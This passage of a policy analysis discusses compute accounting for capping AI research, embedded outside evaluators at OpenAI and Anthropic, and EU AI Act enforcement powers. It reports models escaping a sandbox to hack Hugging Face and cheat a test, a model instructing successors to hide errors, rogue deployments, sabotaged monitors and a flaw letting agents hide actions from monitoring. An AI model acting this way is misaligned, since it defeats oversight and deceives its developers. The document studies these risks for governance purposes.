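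Dean and Larsen reply that the exact definition matters little as long as a company can't use its other research compute to advance capabilities by much. That is reasonable for a rule meant to slow a whole industry, since a few misclassified experiments wouldn't undo the slowdown. But the auditor then has to judge what a project will lead to as well as what it is for, which is hard to tell from its code and data.

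Developers would also have a reason to argue about every case. If a rule capped capabilities compute at 15 percent, Tarn could use 150,000 chips for it. If Tarn persuaded the auditor to count the use of another 50,000 chips as safety work, it could do a third more capabilities research without exceeding the cap.

As a check, Dean and Larsen would have each disclosure describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities research, chosen in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category actually went to capabilities research, the sample would have a 96 percent chance of including at least one misclassified project. If only 2 percent did, the chance would fall to 45 percent, though six fortnightly samples together would raise it to about 97 percent. These odds assume that a reader can recognise a misclassified project from its description,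 which the company writes.

AI systems would have to do much of the sorting because of the volume of work. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes how METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million fragments of files. METR spent about $400,000 using AI to read them, but was still unsure whether its AI was describing the other agents' conduct truthfully.

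Sorting workloads is easier than reconstructing an attack, and auditors could read a sample instead of everything. But METR was investigating a single incident, while Tarn's agents would produce new transcripts every day. Tarn's AI reviewers might also be versions of the model whose work they were sorting, so an auditor would want to use a different model.

### How much an error of 6 percent matters

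Dean and Larsen don't think their basic procedure could verify a slowdown. A company gains little by lying when it only has to report how it divides its compute, but a great deal when it has to stay under a cap. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even under a cap.

This figure comes from their argument about what auditing could achieve, not from a trial. They also describe building and stress-testing the process as work companies have yet to do, and say that they published quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail".

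If the error is 6 percent of all Tarn's compute, it is 60,000 chips. That would hardly matter in a disclosure that put capabilities research at 64 percent. Under a 15 percent cap, however, the true share could be 21 percent, which is 40 percent more than allowed. If the error is 6 percent of the capabilities figure, it is only 9,000 chips, and the true share would stay close to the cap. A regulator should settle which error it means before it sets a cap.

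Checking the log requires a view of the company much closer to an employee's than to an accountant's. To check that Tarn has put a research job in the right category, an auditor has to read the job's code and look at its data. For internal inference, the auditor needs the transcripts and the links to any experiments the agents started.

Some work would stay hard to classify even with that access. When a customer's agreement prevents Tarn from keeping transcripts, the log contains only the model, time, account and token count. An auditor could ask who the customer is and whether Tarn later received data from that customer, but couldn't read what the model wrote.

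Dean and Larsen worry most about two evasions that don't require an outright lie. A company could have capabilities research done on compute outside the disclosure, or it could put that research in the wrong category. They recommend that companies explicitly state in each report that they are doing neither.

### Whether every restriction needs such an account

Lifland argues that nearly every rule on AI research, short of shutting off the chips, needs a verified account of compute. To verify the account, an auditor must confirm that the compute it can see is divided as claimed and that no other compute is hidden. He applies this even to safeguards, because a company that must monitor its agents could switch off the monitoring on hidden machines.

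These two checks need different powers. To find hidden compute, a body needs a register of chips and an account of their hours. To confirm how a developer divided its compute, it has to judge what jobs were for. Most restrictions call for the search for hidden compute, but fewer call for a judgment about purpose:

| Restriction | What the body must find out | Must it judge purpose? |
|---|---|---|
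| Shut down the chips | Whether they are off | No |
| Cap chip production | What the factories make | No |
| Limit the size of training runs | Which chips trained which model | No |
| Require a safeguard on every agent | Whether any agent runs without it | No |
| Use all compute for customers | Whether every job serves an outside customer | Only customers against the rest |
| Use only older models for AI research | Which model did each job | Research against other work |
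| Cap capabilities research | What each research job was for | Yes, in detail |

Lifland is right in the case of the rule about older models. AI Futures Project suggests that only models trained at least nine months earlier should conduct or assist AI research. Enforcing this rule depends on how compute is divided, because Tarn is still allowed to serve customers with its newest model. The body therefore has to tell customer service apart from research, and make sure that no customer is using the new model to do research for Tarn.

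Putting all compute into customer service would be simpler to enforce. AI Futures Project proposes this as a temporary way to stop frontier training, and would leave idle any chips that customers don't need. The body wouldn't have to distinguish safety research from capabilities research, because it would allow neither. Even so, Tarn could generate a lot of training data before the pause began, and its staff could keep making inference more efficient during the pause.

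A restriction on releasing models takes even less monitoring to enforce, since anyone can see whether a model is public. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* considers a rule that would make developers hold back new models for longer, but notes that the rule wouldn't slow the growth of the models' abilities. Such a rule is therefore not a counterexample to Lifland's claim, which is about restrictions on research.

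Lifland calls the accounts "necessary (or at least highly desirable)" for such rules, and says that publishing them matters less than verifying them. A week later, Dean and Larsen made the softer claim that something like these accounts is evidently needed for restrictions on compute and highly desirable for other restrictions. AI Futures Project had suggested in August that, if the penalties were harsh enough, interviewing whistleblowers and giving them legal protection might be enough to verify how a company divides its compute. The argument therefore makes a strong case for accounting for every chip, but a weaker one for sorting every job by purpose.

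### Minimum shares for customers and safety

The August proposals include a way to avoid most of the sorting. The government could require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, instead of capping capabilities research. The developer could use the remaining 5 percent for any research.

The developer would publish the code and outputs of its safety work, with limited exceptions, and auditors would check that it had done so. They wouldn't have to decide whether the work was really about safety. If Tarn used its safety share to make better models, it would pay for the chips and its competitors would get the results for free. Tarn could also meet part of the requirement by donating compute to outside nonprofits that work on AI safety.

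Tarn could not currently meet both minimums if they covered all its chips, because 70 percent for customers, 25 percent for safety and the 7 percent of chips that are idle add up to 102 percent. The government would have to apply the shares only to chips in use. Of Tarn's 930,000 busy chips, 651,000 would then serve customers, 232,500 would do published safety research and 46,500 would be left for everything else.

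Tarn now uses 250,000 chips to serve customers and run misuse filters, so its customer service would have to more than double. That may be realistic while compute is scarce, since Anthropic told investors that customer demand exceeds its compute. If demand ran out, Tarn could cut its prices or leave chips idle.

The requirement to serve customers still needs enforcement. AI Futures Project would have developers agree not to buy AI-generated data from outside and not to train on data from serving their own customers. Auditors would have to confirm compliance by inspecting each developer's training data as well as its accounts.

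Requiring publication can also hinder safety research. Safety experiments are most useful when researchers run them on the newest models with the company's actual training code. But Tarn won't want to use its best algorithms in work that it must publish, so its safety team might study older or simpler systems instead. A stricter publication requirement is easier for the government to enforce, but researchers may learn less about the newest models.

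AI Futures Project would start with a share of about 5 percent, low enough to be acceptable even if companies used all of it for capabilities. Companies would publish all results and most code, but could withhold approved exceptions, such as code that reveals a model's design. Researchers could ask the auditors to let them withhold more, and the auditors would make sure any capabilities progress was still made public. If the arrangement produced useful safety work without much capabilities progress, the government could raise the share to 25 percent.

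These exceptions require some of the judgment that publication was meant to remove. An auditor deciding what Tarn may withhold has to recognise progress on capabilities within a safety project, a distinction that Dean and Larsen find hard to define. Still, the auditor would have to make that distinction only when someone asked for an exception, not for every workload in the log.

The August paper also assumes that published safety work would still advance capabilities. It models the 25 percent share as advancing capabilities as much as an extra 5 percent of compute spent on them directly, for a total of 10 percent instead of 5. The extra 5 percent is an assumption, and the real spillover might be larger if competitors build on each other's published results.

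As an alternative, they consider leaving the safety work private. Auditors would confirm that it was safety research and estimate how much the company could gain by using its findings in frontier models. This would protect useful research better than publication would, but auditors would have to judge every substantial project.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* suggests starting with a hard cap on all the compute that companies use for internal research. The body would then only have to separate compute used for research from compute used to serve customers, not safety research from capabilities research. But safety teams would have to compete with other research teams for limited chips, and a company in a close race might cut the safety teams' share first.

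### How much time reallocation might buy

Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors, by a year. They say a year is most likely too little to prevent AI systems from taking control from people, and they would use the year to set up something more durable. If Tarn started from the 66 percent in their example, it would have to move 510,000 chips to comply with the cap.

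ChinaTalk, an outlet that covers China and technology, tests the common objection that China would catch up in the meantime. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. It concludes that restricting American developers' compute or their use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it.

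One of its reasons is that each step up in ability takes a multiple of the previous step's compute, so a developer that gives up a large share of its chips loses less ground than one might expect. For the same reason, a large cut may slow the developer less than supporters of the cut hope.

Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* criticises Plan A for letting compute build up during a pause in AI software. If the deal between the United States and China broke down, that compute would make the intelligence explosion much faster. Tarn's reallocated chips would pose the same problem on a smaller scale. They would still be in its data centres, and Tarn could move them back to research as soon as the cap ended or it decided to break the rule. Frequent disclosures, if accurate, would at least reveal such a move within weeks.

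Dean and Larsen hope that companies will start without being told to. If a company could prove how it divided its compute, its rivals could trust that it was slowing down and do the same. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company won't slow its research alone and that its business plan depends on AI that improves AI.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the American law firm Holland & Knight, warns that if AI developers agreed to slow down together, a court could treat them as competitors unlawfully restricting output. A cap on research therefore seems unlikely to work unless the government imposes or at least approves it.

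### Waiting for a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, proposes that the government specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. The government would encourage a company to move chips and staff only if its research passed the threshold. Those resources could go to serving customers, building new applications, or research that would make further automation safer, including defences against misuse.

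A strict rule that takes effect only after AI research accelerates dramatically appeals to people who disagree about the danger. Those who expect only a modest speed-up can accept the rule because they don't expect it ever to apply. The evidence doesn't rule out either view. IFP notes that Anthropic's testing of its recent Mythos models suggested a faster trend in capabilities, whereas Epoch AI's independent testing showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026.

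A conditional rule would also spare Tarn from moving half its chips for a danger that might not arrive. IFP wants any intervention to affect only activities that could do serious and irreversible harm, without slowing the spread of existing AI or creating a regulator that others could misuse. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, their own summary of the same report, Fist, Khan and colleagues still say they aren't certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

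It is hard to know when Tarn has crossed the threshold. Suppose the threshold is AI agents doing 90 percent of the work on its next model without human direction. The compute account can show how many chips the agents used, but not how much of the research they did or how dangerous it was. Someone inside the company would have to judge both before the rule took effect. Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI research, goes further, arguing in ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier at all.

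AI Futures Project warns that waiting for a milestone is also risky, because the government might change its mind before the milestone arrives, or companies might pass more dangerous milestones while experts are still arguing about whether they have reached the first. IFP accepts the need to prepare and recommends that companies start sharing information on how far they have automated their research. It also wants at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that would write guidelines for managing the risks of rapid progress.

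Tarn would also need a working log before it crossed the threshold. If it began sorting its workloads only afterwards, the body would have no record of how Tarn had previously divided them between research and customer service, and the research could continue for months while auditors learned to read the entries. The body could reduce its reach by letting Tarn keep the detailed log itself, with hashes to show that nobody had altered it, and opening the log only if Tarn crossed the threshold.

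## Outside evaluators working inside the developer

An auditor reading Tarn's log would sort jobs into research and customer service, but wouldn't check whether Tarn's agents did what staff told them to do, or whether anyone would notice if they didn't. AI companies have begun to admit embedded evaluators to answer questions like these. Embedded evaluators are outside assessors who work inside a developer with continuing access to its unpublished models and records. Like a supervisor, they watch the work and judge it, but so far they can't order the company to stop.

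### From a pledge to four agreements

In September 2026 Dario Amodei called on AI developers to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and Anthropic committed to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September that his company would match the commitment. Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models. Anthropic named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

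On 29 September President Trump and executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page voluntary agreement that creates no legal duties. Trump told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the companies promised to set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they expose. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and a board committee oversees everyone involved. An auditor could probably do the outside assessment in occasional visits, so the accord seems to require less than Amodei and Altman had promised.

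METR already had some experience working inside developers. For its frontier risk report of May 2026, it worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic to study what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies that built them. The podcast host Robert Wiblin says a tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic for the report, imagining he was an evil version of the company's model, Claude. His task was to avoid detection while starting a "rogue deployment", in which a model runs outside the company's control. By mid-October, Anthropic had also given six METR researchers employee-level access, according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*.

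OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos para detectar si sus modelos de IA intentan* (2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* set out what each will do:

| Assessor | What it will examine | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Only agreed questions, models and periods |
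| Goodfire | What happens inside a model while it trains | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and whether OpenAI's monitors recognise such behaviour | METR sets its own priorities in the study of the run; the scope of the monitoring study was still under discussion |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's safety tests after training are good enough | A study of how the results affect release decisions will follow in 2027 |

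### What Apollo can see and publish

Apollo, whose terms are the best documented, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months. It specialises in scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend. At OpenAI it will look for a narrower behaviour it calls subversion, meaning any attempt by a model to undermine the methods that keep it, or its successors, under human control. The concern has some basis, since OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, while still in training, began leaving instructions for future versions of itself to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

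According to Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), published before the agreement, a developer can continue safely only if it can confidently claim that training didn't reward subversion, that demanding tests don't provoke it, that no model attempted it while working inside the company, and that the company would detect a model reasoning about it.

These claims need different evidence, almost none of which is in a compute account. Apollo can check what training rewarded by reading relevant code and datasets and the records of reinforcement learning runs, including the model's written reasoning and its scores. It can run its own tests by questioning versions of a model saved partway through training, using tools and computing power that OpenAI supplies. OpenAI will also show it monitoring systems and behaviour those systems have flagged.

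OpenAI can withhold material for security, intellectual property or technical reasons. It agreed not to withhold anything merely because it was unfavourable, though Apollo would find it hard to tell why material was withheld without seeing it. Apollo can suggest employees to interview, but OpenAI must approve them. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before discussing anything substantive. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

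Apollo will publish two reports, one on training and the other on testing, internal use and detection. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but Apollo can explain how the gaps affect its conclusions. The rule for what employees say in conversation is stricter. Suppose an engineer at Tarn told an evaluator, under similar terms, that a monitor had been off for a weekend. The evaluator could publish this only after confirming it independently or getting a formal statement from Tarn. If Tarn refused, the evaluator could report the refusal and explain how it limited the findings.

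This improves on OpenAI's previous arrangement. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each had one researcher inside OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI escorted both researchers and issued them devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators weren't free to disclose that it had, so readers couldn't tell whether something important was missing. Apollo's reports should at least show where the gaps are.

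Apollo's agreement lets it tell the public about a danger but includes no announced power to stop one. If Apollo found in the second month that a model was sabotaging its own monitors, it could warn OpenAI's staff, who would decide whether to pause the run.

### Why evaluators want to start during training

Apollo Research argued for this kind of access before it had any. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists three weaknesses of testing only the final version of a model shortly before release. First, the worst failures may happen earlier, while the model is working inside the company, when it could begin a rogue deployment or corrupt the training of its successor. Second, testers who see only the model can't judge the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every place the model runs, and these also affect how dangerous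 the model is. Third, a model may recognise a test and behave better than usual.

Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that release to the public is "just no longer the important barrier for harm". His claim is persuasive for a company like Tarn, whose agents write much of its software. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why* reports that the share of OpenAI's compute used for writing code with AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. A model that falsified a few experimental results could mislead the researchers building the next one, and a test before release might come months after the damage.

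There is less evidence that evaluators need to examine training itself. Apollo Research says it is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training than in the finished model. If scheming is equally hard to detect at every stage, training records won't help evaluators find it. Apollo thinks it probably is easier to detect during training, and that even a plausible chance of this justifies examining the records. Either way, the records can also show whether a company trained a model specifically to do well on a test, which would make a good score misleading. John Steidley of Palisade Research gives the example of a test of whether models resist being shut down, according to TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research*.

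OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing* says the company has supported independent tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. But those tests took place before a release and focused on what the models could do. Testing an early version from outside reveals little about how the company uses its models at work.

### What would have exposed the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had deliberately lowered their safeguards and ran them in a sandbox that was meant to be sealed. The models escaped and broke into Hugging Face, which hosted answers to the test. One of the test's creators told Doan and Anderson (*Creator of Test That OpenAI Models Tried to Cheat Sounds Alarm*) that earlier models had cheated on it without leaving the sandbox. This time, OpenAI took more than a week to notice, according to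 Mowshowitz (*Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*).

A compute account would almost certainly have missed this. OpenAI was running an ordinary evaluation on its own chips and would have logged the hours that way, so the quarterly totals would have balanced. Even a disclosure that separated research from customer service would have put the job in the correct category. The models also used other companies' machines, and that work would not have appeared in OpenAI's account.

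A network tap on the chips might have helped, since a sealed test shouldn't send traffic to another company. But someone would have had to tell the compute body which jobs were meant to be sealed, and the body would have had to watch the traffic as it arrived. A tap that keeps only hashes for a later audit would have preserved the evidence but wouldn't have raised an alarm.

A certificate for the training run would have been no more useful, because the models escaped during a test. It could have described the run's size, code or data accurately without preventing the escape. A safety certificate would have been more useful if it also covered the company's planned tests of the model. Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI's models had regularly broken out of their sandboxes and that people had repeatedly warned the company. A certifier who asked for the record of past escapes would have had good reason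 to refuse to approve a test with lowered safeguards and nobody watching.

An embedded evaluator could have seen that record without waiting for an application. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers stationed inside OpenAI could have prevented the break-in. But OpenAI's own employees missed it for a week. An outsider might have been less willing to accept an unsupervised test, but six outsiders wouldn't have watched every test.

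The review by METR and Redwood is better evidence that an outsider's view helps. In three weeks, two researchers found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities affecting its working safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. The researchers looked for weaknesses in the monitoring, which is probably the most useful thing a small team can do, because a repaired monitor keeps working after the team has left.

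Evaluators working under the November agreements might still have missed the break-in. Apollo's question about internal use could cover a similar escape if it involved an agreed model in an agreed period. METR's study of bad behaviour concerns a training run, and none of the four assessors is assigned to supervise cyberattack tests. They would be more likely to find such an incident in the records than to interrupt it.

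### How much confidence an audit can give

A report from an embedded evaluator could mean that the company's documents looked consistent, or that the evaluator had ruled out a cover-up. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers can tell which. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company provides and can mainly judge a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions.

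Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a starting point for frontier AI generally. They recommend AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It requires more access to unpublished information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at its risks. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

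Brundage and colleagues consider neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 feasible yet, for technical and organisational reasons, and call for research and early trials to change that. The highest level is so demanding because, to rule out deception at Tarn, an auditor would have to know that its records were both genuine and complete. Genuine transcripts would prove little if Tarn ran other agents on chips the auditor never saw. The auditor would therefore need a reliable account of all Tarn's compute, and the tools for producing one without relying on the company's own claims aren't ready.

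Apollo's pilot seems to fall between AAL-1 and AAL-2. It gives deep access to unpublished material but covers only a few agreed questions and leaves out much of the company. Its reports may also date quickly, because OpenAI may be using a different model by the time the four-month pilot ends. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to come with a list of the assumptions it depends on and to lapse when one of them no longer holds. They would combine periodic deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after a serious incident or a new release.

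Staff from Apollo, METR and Transluce are among the paper's many co-authors, and their organisations stand to gain if auditing becomes normal. But the paper does not claim that auditing is already reliable, and it recommends starting with no more than what the best auditors do now.

### Who chooses the evaluators and who can send them away

Developers let evaluators in voluntarily and can stop doing so. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI Futures Project, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that the companies "have all the bargaining power". SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' abilities in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to test Astra before release but got four. The industry's voluntary standard says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A company that can shorten a five-day test could presumably shorten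 a four-month visit too.

Altman's pledge and the accord have some force even without a law behind them. If a company expelled an evaluator who could make the expulsion public, customers and politicians would want to know why. But this pressure is weakest when the company quietly narrows the evaluator's work instead of ending it. Kokotajlo wants a law that requires companies to admit evaluators and specifies how much they must be able to examine. That would help more than a duty merely to hire an evaluator, which a company could satisfy with a very small assignment.

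Financial ties are another problem. Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group that promotes Anthropic's tools to other firms. If Accenture published something Anthropic disliked, it could lose much more than the evaluation contract. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

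METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it access to models and free use of them. It has acknowledged that this encourages it to stay on good terms with the companies. It also works in a research centre that hosts some of the companies' employees, and some METR staff have close personal relationships with them. Evaluators with no such ties are hard to find. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with enough expertise will usually have crossed paths during their careers.

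Goodfire is a more awkward case because its work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that the work looks much like a contract to improve OpenAI's models, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly declined. Its findings could make the models safer, but outsiders shouldn't treat the work as an independent check on OpenAI.

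Brundage and colleagues would require auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also want a separate nonprofit to oversee auditors and be able to withdraw their accreditation. These measures would deal with the worst conflicts of interest better than asking each evaluator to manage its own. They wouldn't produce more experts, though, and a long waiting period could make the shortage of them worse.

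Even independent evaluators have imperfect methods. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticised many studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. The institute compared them to 1970s research that exaggerated chimpanzees' ability to use sign language. Researchers who tried many times to make a model commit blackmail showed that it could, but not that it would. Evaluations can also err in the opposite direction, because a model that notices it is being tested may hide behaviour it would show elsewhere.

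Working inside the company should reduce both problems, because evaluators can study what models did in ordinary use and rely less on staged scenarios. This is perhaps the best argument for letting them in. They would still have to infer a model's aims from its actions and its written reasoning. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks such evidence can be informative. He told NPR that there is now fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of some distant goal. But he warned that it is very difficult to know how far results apply outside the settings where researchers obtained them.

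A developer also produces far more material than a small team could read. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners who work inside banks, but Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replies that large banks get teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Suppose six evaluators each worked 40 hours a week at Tarn, and Tarn ran 4,000 experiments a week. Even if they did nothing but read about experiments, they would have less than four minutes for each one. They would have to read a sample or use AI to read for them, so they would need to choose their questions carefully.

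Mowshowitz's main complaint is that OpenAI's agreements don't keep Altman's promise. He welcomes the pilot, especially since nobody forced OpenAI to admit the assessors, and he thinks they are credible. But an employee doesn't normally need permission to talk to colleagues. OpenAI presented the agreements as part of its commitments under the accord and didn't mention Altman's earlier pledge, which Mowshowitz takes as a sign that the company may be retreating from it. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards full access.

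OpenAI told NPR (in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio) that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects its relationships with evaluators to deepen. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. The company has a legitimate interest in keeping its methods from competitors, and AI companies fear that evaluators could take what they learn to a rival. These concerns might justify company devices, escorts and limits on what evaluators publish. They are a weaker reason to keep evaluators away from staff, who may be the only people who know what the written records leave out.

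### Whether a compute body should do this work

Very little of what Apollo will examine at OpenAI is compute. Whether a model was rewarded for deceiving people is unrelated to how many chips it trained on. Someone who is good at checking serial numbers and chip-hours can't necessarily interpret a model's reasoning, so a compute body that took on this work would need a second staff with different skills.

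There is still a case for combining the two roles. A compute body would have the legal right of entry that embedded evaluators lack, and it might already have the power to stop a job. It would also be looking for some of the same things, since a rogue deployment on Tarn's chips is an unauthorised use of Tarn's compute.

The account of chip-hours would be a poor way to find a rogue model, though. A model secretly running on 1,000 of Tarn's chips would use 168,000 chip-hours a week, which is 0.1 percent of Tarn's capacity and only 2 percent of the 8.4 million hours that the body couldn't explain in the earlier example. The model could also run inside a legitimate job, and then no hours would be missing. Evaluators who tested Tarn's monitors would have a better chance of finding it.

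A compute body can show evaluators how much they haven't seen. Suppose Tarn gave its evaluators the records of agents running on 150,000 chips, and they found no attempt at subversion. If the compute body's account showed agents running on 180,000 chips, the finding would cover only five sixths of the agents' compute, and the evaluators could ask about the rest. The body would have to know which chips were running agents, but it wouldn't have to read transcripts or judge a model's behaviour.

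A fee on declared chip-hours could also help pay for outside evaluators. A tenth of a cent per chip-hour on Tarn's 1.92 billion declared hours would raise $1.92 million a quarter. An independent office could use the money to hire the evaluators, so that Tarn would neither choose nor directly pay them.

Combining the jobs would make some of the evaluators' work harder. Tarn's engineers might speak freely to a researcher who writes reports, but not to an official who could cut the company's allowance or shut off its chips. A combined body would also hold Tarn's most sensitive secrets and control the resource Tarn most depends on, the concentration of power that critics of compute governance fear.

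Embedded evaluation therefore seems better suited to a separate safety regulator, or to accredited auditors who report to one. The drawback is delay, because an evaluator who found something urgent would have to persuade another institution to act. To shorten the delay, a law could let the safety regulator order a temporary pause and have the compute body confirm that the chips had stopped. The compute body could check this from its usual readings, without deciding whether the evaluator was right.

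## What present laws let authorities see and order

No AI law in force in the European Union or the United States clearly lets an official stop the chips at a company like Tarn. Several laws set compute thresholds, but mainly to decide which developers must explain what they do. Tarn's 30-day run would take about 42 minutes to pass $10^{23}$ FLOP, which the EU treats as one sign of a general-purpose model. It would take just under three days to pass $10^{25}$, where the EU's heavier duties begin. On the 29th day it would pass $10^{26}$, the threshold in the laws of California, New York and Illinois.

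### Notice and risk duties in the EU

The EU AI Act regulates general-purpose models that companies offer in Europe. To decide whether a model is general-purpose, the Commission looks for at least $10^{23}$ FLOP of training and the ability to generate language, images or video and perform a wide range of tasks competently, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale harm that the abilities of the most advanced models could cause. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists examples such as chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has abilities this advanced once its training compute exceeds $10^{25}$ FLOP.

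Under Article 52, Tarn must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing that figure or learning that it will. A developer would work out the size of a run before reserving 100,000 chips for a month, so the deadline could fall before training starts. Tarn may argue in its notice that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk, and the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, based on criteria that include its number of parameters and the size of its dataset. Article 52 doesn't require Tarn to get approval, so it can keep training while officials read the notice.

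Article 55 then requires Tarn to test the model, including by attacking it to look for dangerous behaviour, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. Tarn must also report serious incidents and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from intruders. The clause on risk, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, covers risks from a model's development as well as its sale or use. To check these duties, someone has to judge whether Tarn's tests and safeguards were good enough, which can't be done by arithmetic.

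### What the Commission can demand

The European Commission prefers to begin with informal talks, which it calls "technical compliance dialogues". If these don't satisfy it, it can send a formal request for information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats this power as the foundation of the Commission's other powers, since officials can't assess a developer's compliance without reliable facts. The EU AI Act requires developers to document each general-purpose model's training compute, training time and energy use, so the Commission can ask for those figures. The Act doesn't require developers to keep a similar record of everything their chips did in a quarter.

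Article 92 lets the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules, evaluate a model when a developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The Commission's Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, adopted in July 2026, lets officials see the weights, the source code, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and anything else the developer's own employees can access. Officials may make the developer switch off logs that would reveal what they tested. They can appoint outside experts, but must take into account any contract between the expert and the developer in the previous 12 months, which would count against appointing Accenture to evaluate Anthropic's models.

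This is more access than Apollo obtained from OpenAI, and the developer faces a fine if it refuses. But the access has to suit the aims of a particular evaluation, so it doesn't give the Commission a right to keep people at Tarn all year.

Article 93 lets the Commission require Tarn to reduce the risk after an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may also restrict sales of a model, or have the developer withdraw or recall it. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the Act. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, so the maximum for Tarn would be 600 million euros if it took in 20 billion a year. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings.

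A ban on sales would reduce Tarn's revenue but wouldn't stop its agents from using the same model to write code. An order to reduce the risk might cover that work, but the Commission would have to complete an evaluation first.

### The first requests

The AI Office gained its investigatory powers under the EU AI Act on 2 August 2026 and first used them later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. It required more than 30 companies to explain their training data and copyright policies. It sent developers of the most advanced models separate questions about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. According to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*,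 the security questions include whether models run in environments they can't break out of, which developers answer in writing even though it concerns their daily practice.

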